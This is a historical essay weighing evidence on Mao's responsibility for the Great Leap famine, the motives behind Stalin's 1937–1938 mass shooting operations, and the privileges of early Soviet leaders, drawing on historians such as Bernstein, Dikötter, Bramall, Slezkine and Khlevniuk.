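Shortly after the Shanghai meeting, Mao learned that 25.2 million people were at risk of starvation, and he was worried. On 29 April he wrote to officials at every level down to the production teams, the smallest units of the communes, telling them to ignore impossible targets from above and promise only what they could harvest. If he had stopped there, historians would probably remember him as a leader who made a terrible mistake and began to correct it.

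### Lushan

In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a long letter criticizing the excesses of the Leap and the false harvest reports. He did not mention famine. Much of his criticism resembled what Mao had been saying for months.

Mao replied on 23 July in his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959), where he said he had taken sleeping pills three times and still could not sleep. He described the shortages as "too few vegetables, too few hair-grips, no soap". He admitted that officials had seized villagers' property in the name of communism, and said the party had put this right in about a month. He also recalled that peasants had fed visiting officials only sweet potato gruel and had not smiled at them. He took this as a sign of resentment, though some of those peasants may have had nothing else to serve.

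Mao argued against publishing bad news. He said that if the newspapers printed one mistake by each of China's roughly 700,000 production brigades, the people would rise up and overthrow the government, though he admitted that he was exaggerating. He added that a government that got nine things in ten wrong would deserve to fall, and that he would lead the peasants against it himself. He urged his colleagues to listen to criticism, and described his own habit of listening "for one or two weeks and then counter-attack". He warned that those who had begun to waver were only thirty kilometres from the rightists.

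Peng lost his post, and the party began a new campaign against rightists. It labeled 3.65 million officials as rightists in 1959 and 1960, and admitted in May 1961 that about 70% of these labels had been wrong. In Shizhu, a county in Sichuan, leaders tortured their subordinates to make them find hidden grain, and the subordinates went home and tortured villagers. One commune secretary announced that any official who did not take part in the beatings was a rightist. In the 1959–1960 season the state took 39.7% of a much smaller grain crop, a larger share than ever before.

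Bernstein calls his article "A Study in Wilfulness" because of Mao's conduct after Lushan. Mao had learned in 1958 that officials starved peasants for fear of being labelled rightists, yet he now revived both the label and the policies. He promoted the campaign relentlessly into the spring of 1960. He then expressed concern about deaths again, but did not apply the pressure needed to stop them. Bernstein concludes that Mao "should have known" that the revival would cause at least as many deaths, and that he ignored this to reach extreme ideological and developmental goals.

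This verdict is persuasive because it rests on what Mao had already seen the method do to people, not on what he knew about any particular village in 1960. He may have persuaded himself that the communes had learned their lesson, as he said at Lushan, but he had made it dangerous to tell him otherwise.

### The report from Xinyang

Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, lost about 1.05 million people, or 14% of its population, to hunger and violence. Most died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders tried to hide the deaths and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao did not receive a full report until late October 1960.

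Officials elsewhere also blocked reports of the famine. Bernstein counts six cases in Zhou Xun's documents in which local authorities opened and kept letters to Mao or to party committees. One county secretary in Guizhou had the police withhold 100 letters. One of these was from a propaganda official who had written to Mao about mass starvation and false figures, and who ended up doing hard labour. In Shizhu, some villagers walked to other counties to post their letters.

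The report from Xinyang shocked Mao. He blamed class enemies among the lower officials, as Stalin had blamed saboteurs, but he also ordered investigations across the country and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. This suggests that he did not already know how many people were dying. But he had known a year earlier that the official figures were false, and he could have sent his bodyguards then.

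Other leaders seem to have been just as badly informed about the scale of the famine. Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, turned against the Leap after a long visit to his home region of Hunan in the spring of 1961. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, points out that China had no Soviet-style secret police to report on local officials. He concludes that "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" are not the same as starving people knowingly. His view is fairly close to Bernstein's, because ignorance is culpable only if a person could have known better, and Bernstein shows how much Mao had been told.

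### Grain shipments as evidence of what Beijing knew

Fan and colleagues tried to infer what the government knew from how it distributed grain. Their method relies on a division of powers introduced in 1958. The central government decided how much grain each province had to send away or would receive. The provincial governments decided how much of the rest to sell back to villages that had run short, and Beijing could not easily see those sales.

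Using figures for 1954 to 1966, they estimated a separate number *b* for each year in an equation of this form:

grain sent out of a province = *b* × severity of the famine there + other factors

The other factors include population, the size of the cities, rainfall and lasting differences between provinces. If Beijing was trying to help the provinces that suffered most, it should have taken less grain from them, and *b* should be negative. For grain sold back to the villages, *b* should be positive if the provincial government was trying to help. The paper measures the severity of the famine in four ways, including death rates and the fall in the harvest.

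Fan and colleagues found no sign of help from Beijing until 1961. In some of their calculations, the provinces whose harvests had fallen most even sent out more grain in 1959. Provincial governments, however, were selling more grain back to the hungriest areas by 1959 or earlier. China exported 4.16 million tonnes of grain in 1959, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s, and about 2.7 million in 1960, when by the researchers' estimate ten million people died. State granaries still held 16.5 million tonnes in 1960. Fan and colleagues infer that provincial leaders knew about the famine and the central government did not.

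This inference is convincing about the provinces but much weaker about the central government, which would have moved the grain in the same way if it had known about the famine and not cared.

Fan and colleagues argue that Mao could not have been indifferent, because peasants were his main supporters, hungry peasants had brought down several dynasties, and he did reverse the policy in 1961. They also note that the government had sent relief before. After the Yangtze floods of 1954, it reduced the grain it took from Hubei province from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent in 0.45 million tonnes. But large-scale relief in 1959, unlike the flood relief of 1954, would have meant admitting that the chairman's policy had failed and conceding much of what Peng had said.

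Their own paper also records that a few reports of grain shortages reached Beijing in 1959. The leaders expressed concern and told local officials to find a solution. Some months later the officials replied that the problem was under control, although it had become worse, and Beijing apparently accepted this. So the leaders had been warned but did not check, which is consistent with Bernstein's account.

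Two other groups of economists have explained the pattern with less emphasis on what Mao knew. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that the countryside as a whole had kept enough food to prevent a severe famine, yet more people died in places that grew more grain per person. They blame rigid quotas, which the government based largely on past harvests.

Suppose two counties have the same number of people, and each needs 75 tonnes of grain to survive. The first normally grows 150 tonnes and has a quota of 50. The second normally grows 100 and has no quota. In a bad year both harvests fall by a fifth, to 120 and 80 tonnes. The second county keeps all 80. The first still delivers its 50 tonnes and keeps 70, so people starve in the more productive county even though the two together have the 150 tonnes they need.

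Quotas can do this without anyone intending it. Fan and colleagues reply that the system was less rigid in other years. From 1954 to 1962, provinces with poor harvests generally delivered less grain, except in 1959 and 1960. This is good reason to think that something besides bureaucratic habit affected deliveries in those two years, whether false figures or fear of asking for relief.

James Kung and Shuo Chen studied the officials' careers and found that officials took too much grain partly to improve their chances of promotion, and that they took more where there was more competition for it. An official could do this without believing the harvest figures or believing in communism, as long as he thought his superiors would reward him for delivering the grain.

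### The remark about letting half the people die

The most notorious evidence against Mao is a remark he made at the Shanghai meeting in March 1959. Frank Dikötter, a historian at the University of Hong Kong, used it in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010). He rejects the idea that the state took too much grain by mistake, except perhaps in the autumn of 1958. In *Key Arguments*, a summary of the book, he writes that the party usually "knew very well" that its actions were starving peasants. As evidence, he says that on 25 March Mao ordered the party to take up to a third of all the grain and told the same meeting it was better to "let half of the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill.

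Zhou Xun, who worked with Dikötter, printed the remark in her collection of documents, and some scholars have taken it as proof that Mao was ready to accept mass death. But Bernstein thinks Mao was using hyperbole, as when he spoke casually of half the population dying in a nuclear war. In Bernstein's view, Mao's worry about the deaths in Yunnan and the 25.2 million people at risk shows that Mao did not accept deaths on that scale.

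Other historians think Mao was not talking about people. Anthony Garnaut argued that the starving people in Mao's remark were a metaphor for large industrial projects. Warren Sun of Monash University accused Dikötter of distorting the document. Dikötter answered that he had never heard of such a metaphor, and asked why anyone would choose it during mass starvation.

The archival record largely settles what Mao was discussing. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, has put online the notes that Dikötter obtained from the Gansu provincial archive, catalogued as *Mao Zedong's Remarks at the March 25, 1959, Meeting in Shanghai* and *Mao Zedong's Interjections at the March 26, 1959, Meeting in Shanghai*. Mao commented on grain deliveries on the first day. In the Hebei transcript, he made the remark about dying on the second day, during Bo Yibo's report on industry.

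In that transcript, Bo has just raised the need to cancel some projects. Deng Xiaoping, then a close ally of Mao, interrupts to say that the cuts must be bloody or the year's plan will not be safe. Mao agrees that the people running industry are too soft, and says that spreading their strength too thinly will wreck the Great Leap Forward. If nobody can eat their fill, he asks, does everyone die, or half? He also asks why they should hurry when mankind is only 1.5 million years old. He says he would approve of all 1,078 projects if the country could complete them, but asks why it should start so many if it could not.

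Mao was therefore telling his colleagues to cancel projects so that the rest would get enough steel and machinery. His biographer Philip Short points out that Dikötter and Zhou both left out a related passage in which Mao called for cutting the 1,078 major projects to 500, a little under half, which explains why he spoke of half dying. Deng's comment also answers Dikötter's question about the metaphor, since Deng had just described the same cuts in terms of blood.

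Mao's exact words are uncertain, evidently because the people taking notes wrote down different things. In Zhou's English version he says that it is "better" for half to die, while in the Hebei transcript he only asks the question. Neither version is good evidence that he had decided to let peasants starve, but the comparison was callous, and he knew that people were starving when he made it.

His remarks about grain the day before are more damaging, and nobody disputes their subject. As Li Xiannian, who was in charge of trade, reported on procurement, Mao called for a relentless effort and said that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the crop. He held up Henan, the province that included Xinyang, as the example to follow, saying "He who strikes first prevails".

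Bernstein notes that Mao did not say whether the third included grain that the state would later sell back to villages, which makes a large difference. Even so, Mao's comment weakens Fan and colleagues' argument that fear of revolt would have stopped him from risking a famine. He had considered the danger of revolt and believed he knew how much grain he could safely take, judging by what peasants would tolerate rather than what they needed to eat.

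Subordinates may also have taken Mao's way of speaking as permission. Soon after the meeting, somebody in Shandong put up a poster claiming that Chairman Mao had ordered half the population to starve. Investigators later quoted the secretary of a Sichuan commune, where 14.5% of the members had died, as saying that "a few dead is nothing", because about 30% of people in the Soviet Union had died to build socialism.

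### How many people died

| Source of estimate | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sun Jingxian | Under 2.5 million | Treats most of the missing people as migrants whom officials failed to register |
| Jiang Zhenghua | 17 million | Official population data |
| Four demographic studies of the 1980s | 27 to 30 million | Death rates, censuses and other official data |
| Cao Shuji | 32.5 million | Local histories |
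| Yang Jisheng | 36 million | Party investigations, archives and earlier estimates |
| Dikötter | At least 45 million | Cao's figure, raised to match archival reports |

Sun Jingxian's figure is not credible. Garnaut writes in *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* that Sun, a mathematician with no background in demography, published it in Chinese party journals from 2013 and ignored most of the statistical evidence, including the censuses. Yang Songlin, another writer from the same political circle, noted that the 1964 census found fewer people over 65 than the 1953 census had, which is hard to explain by migration.

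The highest estimates have problems too. Researchers estimate famine deaths by subtracting the deaths expected in normal years from those that occurred. China had roughly 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal rate by one death per thousand lowers the estimate by about 650,000 deaths a year. Dikötter used a normal rate of 10 per thousand. Ó Gráda thinks this is implausibly low, because the rate just after the revolution was probably about 25, and the government could hardly have cut it so far in less than a decade.

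Dikötter points out that several Chinese authors with access to party archives also arrived at high death tolls. But officials sometimes had reasons to exaggerate deaths as well as harvests. Reporting more deaths could get them a lower quota, for example. Most specialist demographers put the toll between 18 million and 32.5 million, and around 30 million seems reasonable, but we can't infer from any of these totals what Mao knew in 1959.

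### Local officials

The economist Chris Bramall thinks historians blame Mao too much for the famine. In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, he compares death rates across the counties of Sichuan, the province that lost the most people. He reasons that if orders from above had decided who died, death rates should have been highest in counties with the most grain to take and a railway or river to carry it away. The pattern should look random if local officials mattered more.

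Famine death rates looked fairly random across Sichuan's counties. Pi and Shuangliu are neighbouring counties on the fertile plain around Chengdu, the provincial capital. In 1960 the death rate in Pi reached 175 per thousand, while in Shuangliu it never rose above 37. In a sample of 84 counties, past harvests and transport links helped predict deaths only if Bramall included five poor counties in the Himalayas. Drought explained only about 12% of the fall in Sichuan's food supply in 1959.

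He attributes the differences to the zeal of local officials. Mao visited both Pi and nearby Guan in March 1958. Officials in Pi set up the first commune in Sichuan that August, and by 1959 they were handing over 135 million kilograms of grain, up from 48 million in 1956. In Guan, deliveries rose from 37 million kilograms in 1957 to 50 million in 1959, and the death rate peaked at 50 per thousand.

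Bramall shows that some officials could soften their orders, and that those who failed to do so were partly to blame. His conclusion that the centre mattered less than these officials is less convincing. His two measures fail to predict deaths, but that does not prove that officials' attitudes explain them. His comparison of Pi and Guan explains why Pi suffered more, but not why death rates rose in almost every county outside the mountains. Bramall himself says that the party leadership created the conditions for the famine by launching the Leap. Officials in Pi were also zealous at a time when Mao was promoting zealous officials and punishing cautious ones.

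Li Jingquan, the party secretary of Sichuan, was one of those zealots. His province sent out more grain than any other in every year from 1957 to 1961. In Sichuan's Yingjing county, officials collected 11 million kilograms in 1960 from a harvest of 9 million. The county's party secretary later received eight years in a labour camp, but Li escaped most of the official blame. In 1962 he compared the Leap to the Long March, the communists' retreat of 1934–1935, which only one in ten had survived, and said: "We are not weak, we are stronger, we have kept the backbone."

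## Whether faith in a perfect future caused mass killing

Li Jingquan spoke of the dead of Sichuan as if they had died for a worthwhile goal. Many writers think this attitude to death explains why communist governments killed so many people. They argue that a cynical dictator kills those who threaten him and stops when he feels safe, while a leader who sincerely expects a perfect society may feel he has no right to stop while anyone stands in its way. If they are right, the Soviet government might have killed fewer people if more Politburo members had only pretended to believe in that future.

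The mass shootings of 1937 and 1938 test this claim better than the famines do, because Stalin undoubtedly intended the deaths, and historians have the orders and the totals.

### A sect waiting for the end of the world

The historian Yuri Slezkine made the most ambitious recent case in *The House of Government* (2017), a history of a Moscow apartment block where about 700 senior officials lived with their families in the 1930s. He argues that the Bolsheviks were a millenarian sect. In *A conversation with Yuri Slezkine*, an interview with Luehrmann and Weir, he defines millenarianism as the expectation that the existing order will soon end violently and be followed by everlasting harmony.

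Slezkine tells the party's history as the story of a failed prophecy. Before 1917 its members were small bands of young people who had given up ordinary life, studied and went to prison together, and waited for the old world to collapse. The revolution seemed to prove them right, but under the NEP the old world was still there, with its shops and traders. Slezkine calls this the "Great Disappointment", after the American believers who waited in vain for Christ's return in 1844. Stalin's drive to collectivize and industrialize was the second attempt. When that also failed to bring the perfect society, the believers looked for hidden enemies to blame. A terror followed, which Slezkine calls the "Last Judgment".

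Slezkine has good evidence that many of the residents thought like this. *The Good People* (2020), an excerpt from his book, describes how the chief censor ordered his staff in 1935 to examine pictures with a magnifying glass, because enemies had supposedly drawn a human head among the beans on a tin's label. In March 1938 Feliks Kon, a 74-year-old revolutionary, wrote to his lover that he would have killed the defendants at Bukharin's trial "with my own hand". According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Red House*, more than 30% of the building's residents were shot or sent to camps, exile or orphanages.

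Benjamin Nathans, reviewing Slezkine's book in The New York Review of Books, complained that it offers little explanation of the terror beyond saying that the Bolsheviks were millenarians and "this is what millenarians do". Fitzpatrick, in the London Review of Books, said Slezkine had persuaded her to take the prophecy seriously, but only up to a point. She thought many Bolsheviks were practical people, and she could not picture Lenin's wife, Krupskaya, awaiting the apocalypse. Jacobin's *The Making of the Soviet Ruling Class* (2020) called Slezkine's portrait of the Bolsheviks as a religious sect "a travesty of history".

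The most detailed criticism, David-Fox's *Bolshevik Millenarianism as Academic Blockbuster* (2018), objects that Slezkine leaves out the modern state, which Lenin and Stalin both wanted to capture and make far more powerful. David-Fox prefers Erik van Ree's description of the Soviet order as a "faith-evidence hybrid". In this view, the communists took their goal on faith but needed science and practical knowledge to build anything and to keep their state alive.

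Slezkine answers that Bolshevism fits his definition of millenarianism, as do early Christianity, the Rastafarians, the Khmer Rouge and the Manson Family. He says he is not drawing an analogy with religion, a word he avoids because nobody can agree on what it means. He adds that the shared label implies no other similarity between these groups, just as calling two of his friends bald implies no other similarity between them.

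This is a fair answer to the charge of loose analogy, but it weakens the explanation. If millenarians don't need to have anything else in common, calling the Bolsheviks millenarian cannot by itself explain why they killed.

### An endless good against a finite cost

A second argument does give a reason for killing. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that for anyone convinced that all human problems have a final solution, no price could be too high to pay for it. The reasoning is simple arithmetic. A leader who counts only lives will favour a killing whenever

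*p* × *n* × *t* > *c*

where *p* is how much he thinks the killing raises the chance of reaching the perfect society, *n* is the number of people in each generation who would live well there, *t* is the number of generations it lasts, and *c* is the number of people he kills.

Suppose a leader in a country of 200 million thinks that shooting 700,000 people would raise the chance of a perfect society by only one in a million. He can then expect to gain 200 good lives per generation, which would add up to 700,000 after 3,500 generations. If he expects the perfect society to last for ever, the expected gain will eventually exceed the number killed, however small the increase in probability, as long as it is above zero.

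But if the shootings lower the chance of a perfect future by one in a million, the same calculation counts just as strongly against them. A sincere believer who reasoned this way ought to be extremely careful about whether killing helps. Stalin was not this careful. In June 1937 he told his military council that citizens had a duty to report failings they noticed, and that their reports would be worthwhile "even if only 5 percent are true". A leader can use this calculation to excuse any number of deaths, but he needs some other belief to conclude that these particular people are in the way.

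Yulia Piatnitskaya, the wife of an arrested official, came close to this reasoning in her diary. In February 1938 she wrote that she trusted her husband but trusted Yezhov's "holy work" even more, and that if the party's health required sacrifices, one had to find the strength to bear them. Her only obvious reason for writing this was that she was trying to believe it. The entry is good evidence of how a believer could accept the terror, though she had no part in ordering it.

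The men who did order the killing made a similar calculation about a much nearer goal, preparing for war, which did not require them to expect a perfect society. Molotov said decades later that perhaps one or two in ten of those arrested were innocent, but that war was coming and any delay was out of the question. He summed up Stalin's policy as "better an innocent head less, than hesitations during the war".

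### The mass operations of 1937–1938

On 2 July 1937 Stalin sent regional party and police chiefs a Politburo decision on former kulaks and criminals who had returned home from exile or prison. The chiefs had five days to report how many of these people they proposed to shoot and how many to send to prison or camps. Khrushchev, then the party leader in Moscow, proposed shooting 8,500 people in Moscow province and sending 32,805 to prison or camps.

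At the end of the month, Order No. 00447 set the province's quotas at 5,000 and 30,000. An abridged text in Yezhov's *Mass Repressions* (1937) also sets a quota for shooting 10,000 prisoners in the police's own camps.

Troikas, three-member boards usually made up of the local police chief, party secretary and prosecutor, passed the sentences. A policeman from Tyumen later testified that he had sometimes presented 50 or 60 people's cases in an hour. Marc Jansen and Nikita Petrov describe the preparations in *Stalin's Loyal Executioner* (2002), a study of Yezhov. At a meeting with regional police chiefs that July, Yezhov reportedly said it would not matter much if they shot an extra thousand people. When one of the chiefs asked what to do with prisoners over seventy, Yezhov told him to shoot them.

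The regions soon used up their quotas and asked for more, as Moscow encouraged them to do. Omsk province began with permission to shoot 1,000 people. By 10 December its troika had sentenced 11,050 to death, and the police chief wrote to Yezhov asking him to approve the 50 sentences that exceeded the province's latest quota.

In separate "national operations", which had no quotas, the police arrested people with real or imagined links to hostile countries, among them Poles, Germans, Latvians, Finns and railway workers who had come back from Manchuria. Regional officials sent case summaries to Moscow in albums, and officials there went through 600 to 2,000 cases in an evening. Only about a third of the people they sentenced in the German operation were German.

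| Operation | People sentenced | Of these, to death |
|---|---|---|
| Order No. 00447, as planned | 268,950 | 75,950 |
| Order No. 00447, as carried out | 767,397 | 386,798 |
| All national operations | about 335,500 | 247,157 |
| Polish operation alone | about 140,000 | more than 111,000 |

These operations account for roughly nine in ten of the 700,000 or so executions of those years. Party members made up less than a tenth of the victims, not counting people the party had expelled earlier. This is a serious problem for Slezkine's account of believers turning on one another, and for Halfin's (2009) claim that communists "killed the similar, not the different". Both accounts describe what happened to the Old Bolsheviks, but most of the people the police shot had never belonged to the party.

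### Which explanation fits best

Khlevniuk's explanation, that Stalin feared a fifth column, fits the choice of victims much better. The term dates from October 1936, when General Emilio Mola had four columns advancing on Madrid and claimed to have a fifth inside the city. Khlevniuk's biography, *Stalin*, describes how Stalin blamed the Spanish Republic's defeats on traitors. In February 1937, a telegram from Moscow told his representatives in Spain to press for a purge of the army's headquarters. Around the same time, Stalin wrote a note beside a passage in a draft speech by Molotov about people who had left the party, saying it would be worse if they left during a war.

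Stalin probably believed in the danger, since he had little reason to pretend in a telegram to his own men or a note on a draft. Whitewood likewise finds that the army purge began because Soviet leaders mistakenly thought foreign agents had infiltrated the high command. The lists of victims include people a frightened dictator would worry about, such as peasants who had lost their farms, priests, members of banned parties and men who had fought for the Whites. The timing also fits a fear of foreign attack. Germany and Japan signed a pact against international communism in November 1936, and Japan invaded China in July 1937. That autumn the police deported about 172,000 Koreans from the Soviet Far East.

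Jansen and Petrov also point to the elections of December 1937. The new constitution gave former kulaks and priests the vote, and Yezhov's order was supposed to be carried out by early December. Stalin later credited the repressions with the success of the elections. But the party abandoned contested elections in October, and in January 1938, after the vote, the Politburo approved another 48,000 executions. The elections can therefore explain some of the timing but not why the killing continued.

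Fear of a fifth column does not explain why Stalin was afraid of these particular people, or why Yezhov wanted old men shot. In *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), the political scientist Jonathan Leader Maynard argues that mass killing grows out of ordinary ideas about security, such as threat, guilt and duty, that an ideology has pushed to extremes. Its organizers say that civilians are dangerous and guilty of serious crimes, and that there is no alternative to violence. Maynard considers these ideas more important than a wish to remake society.

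In 1937, Soviet ideology could make a man look dangerous because he had owned two cows and hired a labourer in 1928. A government without a theory of class struggle would have had no reason to keep a file on him. Leader Maynard also thinks an ideology can help organize killing even when many of those involved are not deeply committed to it. Sergei Mironov, the police chief of Western Siberia, told Yezhov that the evidence against some prisoners was unconvincing. He still told his officers that they could arrest 20,000 people if necessary, and told them to find places to bury the bodies. According to The Nation, his way of filling quotas quickly became a model for the whole country.

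The historian Peter Holquist puts more weight on war. He argues that the Bolsheviks learned methods such as requisitioning, deportation and surveillance in the First World War and the civil war, when other Russian governments used them too, and then kept using them in peacetime. A letter from July 1937 supports him. In it Yefim Shchadenko, a senior army official, told an old comrade that they had to destroy the traitors without mercy, "the way we did during the Civil War". But the leaders did not see the two periods as identical. Spencer (2020), in *Repressions Are Necessary; the Newspaper Hype Is Not*, quotes the historian David Shearer's observation that the leaders had openly called their civil war violence terror, but thought of the mass operations as a cleansing. Wartime habits explain how readily officials turned to shooting people by category, but not why so much of it happened in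 1937, since the same men already had those habits in 1926.

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino argues that leaders choose mass killing as a strategy when they think it will achieve their most important goals. Stalin's tight control fits this view well. He approved increases in the quotas, and Khlevniuk thinks he could have stopped the operations whenever he wanted. But the purge of the army badly weakened it before the German invasion of 1941. If Stalin ordered the purge for strategic reasons, he relied on false beliefs about who his enemies were, and those beliefs need explaining. Valentino's account allows for such beliefs, and Leader Maynard counts him among the writers who see strategy and ideology as intertwined.

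Jansen and Petrov also give the best argument for a utopian motive. Stalin announced in November 1936 that the borders between classes were disappearing, and they think he used the shootings to make this true. The order did tell the police to deal with anti-Soviet elements "once and for all", but it justified this by the need to protect the Soviet people and state from sabotage, and did not mention a classless future. The theory also doesn't explain the national operations well, because they targeted Poles and others by nationality rather than class.

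Fear of a fifth column therefore best explains the mass operations, provided we add Leader Maynard's point that ideology shaped who seemed dangerous. On this explanation, Stalin's beliefs about spies and saboteurs mattered more than his beliefs about the future.

### Comparing governments and sects

If faith in a perfect future caused mass killing, the two should usually appear together.

| Case | Did they expect a perfect future? | Did they control a state? | Did they kill civilians on a large scale? |
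|---|---|---|---|
| Tolstoyans and Dukhobors in Russia | Yes, by Slezkine's definition | No | No |
| Mensheviks in Georgia, 1918–1921 | Yes, as Marxists | Yes | Not on a comparable scale |
| Soviet Union, 1937–1938 | Yes, officially | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet Union after 1953 | Yes, officially | Yes | No |
| Allied bombing of Germany and Japan, 1940–1945 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guatemala, 1978–1983 | No | Yes | Yes |

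Two cases in *Ideology and Mass Killing* show that governments can kill civilians on a mass scale without pursuing a utopia. Allied bombers killed hundreds of thousands of civilians to win the Second World War, and Guatemala's military government massacred Maya villagers to defeat left-wing guerrillas.

The peaceful sects are limited evidence that faith in a perfect future does not lead to mass killing, because they had no army or police. The Immanent Frame, a website on religion and society, notes that Slezkine counts the Tolstoyans and the Dukhobors as millenarian, and both groups were pacifist. Millenarians who held power are a fairer comparison. The Anabaptists who ruled the German city of Münster in 1534–1535 executed opponents, the Taiping rebels in China fought one of the deadliest civil wars in history, and the Khmer Rouge killed a large part of Cambodia's population. But several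 of these groups were also at war, so it is hard to tell how much of the violence came from their faith and how much from the danger they faced.

Other Marxists make a better comparison, because they shared the Bolsheviks' prophecy. The Immanent Frame's *Bolshevism as secular religion* suggests that Slezkine should have looked at the German socialists. The Mensheviks are an even closer match, because they had belonged to the same party as Lenin. When they governed Georgia, they held competitive elections, though their troops put down local risings harshly. They shared Lenin's belief in the goal but not in the method, and this seems to have made a great difference.

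Fear of a fifth column did not always lead to mass killing either. In 1942 the American government feared that people of Japanese descent would help an invader, and it forced about 120,000 of them from their homes into camps. This was a grave injustice, but the government did not shoot them by quota. American officials had to deal with courts, newspapers and elections, and they had no theory that history required destroying an enemy class. We can't tell from one comparison which of these differences mattered most.

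If later communist leaders still believed in the doctrine, the fall in killing after 1953 suggests that the doctrine alone was not enough to cause mass killing. But they may have stopped believing in it, and in that case the fall is what we would expect if sincere belief had caused the killing.

Comparing periods within Stalin's lifetime avoids some of this difficulty. Halfin, in *Individual Truth and Party Truth* (2007), notes that the party killed almost none of its own members until the mid-1930s, although its early members had been at least as fervent. Stalin ended the mass operations in November 1938. He continued to order executions, including those of about 22,000 Polish prisoners in 1940, but never again as many in so short a time as during the mass operations. It is very unlikely that he lost his faith in communism that November, so something else must explain why he ended the operations.

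In 1937 Khrushchev proposed thousands of people for shooting. As Soviet leader he still seems to have taken the promise of communism seriously, and he still used force. He sent tanks into Hungary in 1956, and soldiers shot striking workers in Novocherkassk in 1962. But he presided over no mass operations. He no longer had Stalin above him asking for numbers, and he did not think that hundreds of thousands of hidden enemies were waiting for a war.

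## How the leaders lived, and whether it shows what they believed

People who doubt that communist leaders believed in equality often point to how they lived. Stalin had several country houses, and Mao had villas in provinces where peasants had starved. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, collected foreign cars. Admirers point to Lenin's small salary and Mao's patched dressing gown. Both sides assume that someone who wants an equal society will live like everyone else.

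### Lenin's salary and the food commissar's dinners

In November 1917 the new government capped ministers' pay at 500 roubles a month, plus 100 for each family member who could not work. Lenin drafted the decree. The following spring his office manager, Vladimir Bonch-Bruevich, raised Lenin's pay to 800 roubles. On 23 May 1918 Lenin gave him "a severe reprimand" for the obviously illegal increase, in a note published in 1933 as *To V. D. Bonch-Bruyevich*. In January 1920 Lenin sent him 4,000 roubles and insisted on paying for his private library himself.

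Lenin allowed exceptions to the pay limit. In 1918 he agreed to pay engineers and other experts far more, and publicly called this a step back from the principles of the Paris Commune. In May 1919 he asked his colleagues to double the pay of Tsiurupa, the food commissar, from 2,000 roubles to 4,000. Prices had risen so far that dinners for Tsiurupa's family of seven would have cost 2,520 roubles a month. The family took four dinners instead of seven, and Lenin wrote that they were underfed. Tsiurupa was in charge of the country's grain but could not feed his teenage children properly, so he was evidently not taking any of it for himself.

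As money lost its value, rations came to matter more than pay. At the end of 1920 Lenin signed a decree that set a monthly ration for "irreplaceable" staff in Moscow (Council of People's Commissars, *Privileged rations at the end of 1920*). The ration included 20 pounds of flour, 10 pounds each of meat and fish, a pound and a half of butter and a pound of soap. An official could draw up to four such rations for himself and his family. Life on these rations was far from luxurious, according to the translator, but most people in Moscow had much less.

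### The party quarrel of 1920

In September 1920 Anton Vlasov, a wounded Red Army officer, sent the Central Committee an angry letter, which appears in English in *Soviet History* (2024). He claimed that the government had given three officials a country estate that factory workers had wanted for a children's camp. He wrote that the wives of leading communists rode to their dachas, or country houses, in "huge hats with bird-of-paradise feathers" while wounded soldiers trudged across Moscow. He exempted Lenin, whom he called the only real revolutionary "who lives in a spartan manner". The historian Simon Pirani, who translated the letter, warns that some of these stories may be exaggerated but says that many ordinary communists felt the same way.

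Preobrazhensky, by then one of the party's three secretaries, had already warned the leadership that local communists spoke the words "from the Kremlin" with hostility and contempt. His memorandum appears in *La question des privilèges de l'appareil du Parti communiste de l'URSS*, a French edition of documents by him and Felix Dzerzhinsky, the head of the Cheka. He wanted the party to compare how communists lived inside and outside the Kremlin, cut what the Kremlin received, and take away cars that officials used mostly for personal trips.

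That September a party conference appointed three men to investigate. They concluded that Lenin, Trotsky, Stalin and their neighbours had too much living space, and suggested dividing some of the rooms, but found their other privileges fairly modest. They reported on 2 March 1921, during the Kronstadt rebellion, and the party dropped the subject.

Later that year Dzerzhinsky, the head of the secret police, proposed something more drastic, a union of officials who would live like average factory workers for six months. They would move into workers' hostels, eat in canteens and hand over their spare shoes, clothes and furniture. Every fifty members would elect three people to check that they were keeping their word. In his notes he added that members should have no kitchen at home. The union never came into being, but the draft is good evidence that Dzerzhinsky took equality seriously, because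 he was volunteering for the discomfort himself.

The party came to accept larger differences in income. In 1920 the government limited the highest managers' pay to five times the minimum wage, but it soon raised the limit to eight times. Pirani's *Notes from a Revolution Dying* (2008) cites a 1924 survey in which more than 80,000 state officials admitted earning more than the limit, 1,500 of them thirty times the minimum. In 1922 a party conference also granted 15,000 "responsible officials" extra income and benefits. A few weeks before that conference, a car worker named Vladimir Petrzhek resigned from the party, telling his comrades that he could wait for communism but could not bear the inequality among communists themselves.

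### Stalin's shops and houses

The "party maximum", a cap on party members' pay, largely held until the end of the 1920s. According to the World Socialist Movement's *The Soviet opposition*, officials then gained access to special shops and dining rooms with fixed prices, and later to their own hospitals, rest homes and dachas. In February 1932 the party abolished the cap. A Politburo document, *On the rates for communist business executives and engineering and technical personnel* (2020), freed communist specialists from it in every branch of the economy. Time reported that Stalin had "moved quietly" to triple the pay of himself and 2.5 million other communists. That must be an exaggeration, because most party members earned too little for the cap to affect them.

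Access to goods mattered more than pay. From the start of 1931 the state divided the population into four classes for food supplies. Batson (2016), in *Was actually existing socialism really an egalitarian system?*, argues that political status replaced income as the source of inequality. An official with a modest salary and a pass to a closed shop could eat better than a well-paid worker who had to queue.

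Stalin had houses at Kuntsevo and Zubalovo near Moscow and several more in the south. Gateway to Russia's *7 popular legends about Stalin* rejects the belief that he was an ascetic, and lists the cars, private doctors and large household staffs he had. But the same site's *How Joseph Stalin would spend his summer vacations* describes the southern houses as plain inside, with narrow corridors and low doors. Both accounts can be true, because Stalin had many privileges but seems to have cared little for display.

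Brezhnev loved cars, and foreign governments, knowing this, gave him several, including a Cadillac, a Lincoln and a Mercedes. When President Nixon presented the Lincoln at Camp David in 1973, Brezhnev drove him down a mountain road at alarming speed. In a Soviet joke, Brezhnev shows his mother his houses and cars, and she asks what he will do if the communists come back.

### How unequal was the country?

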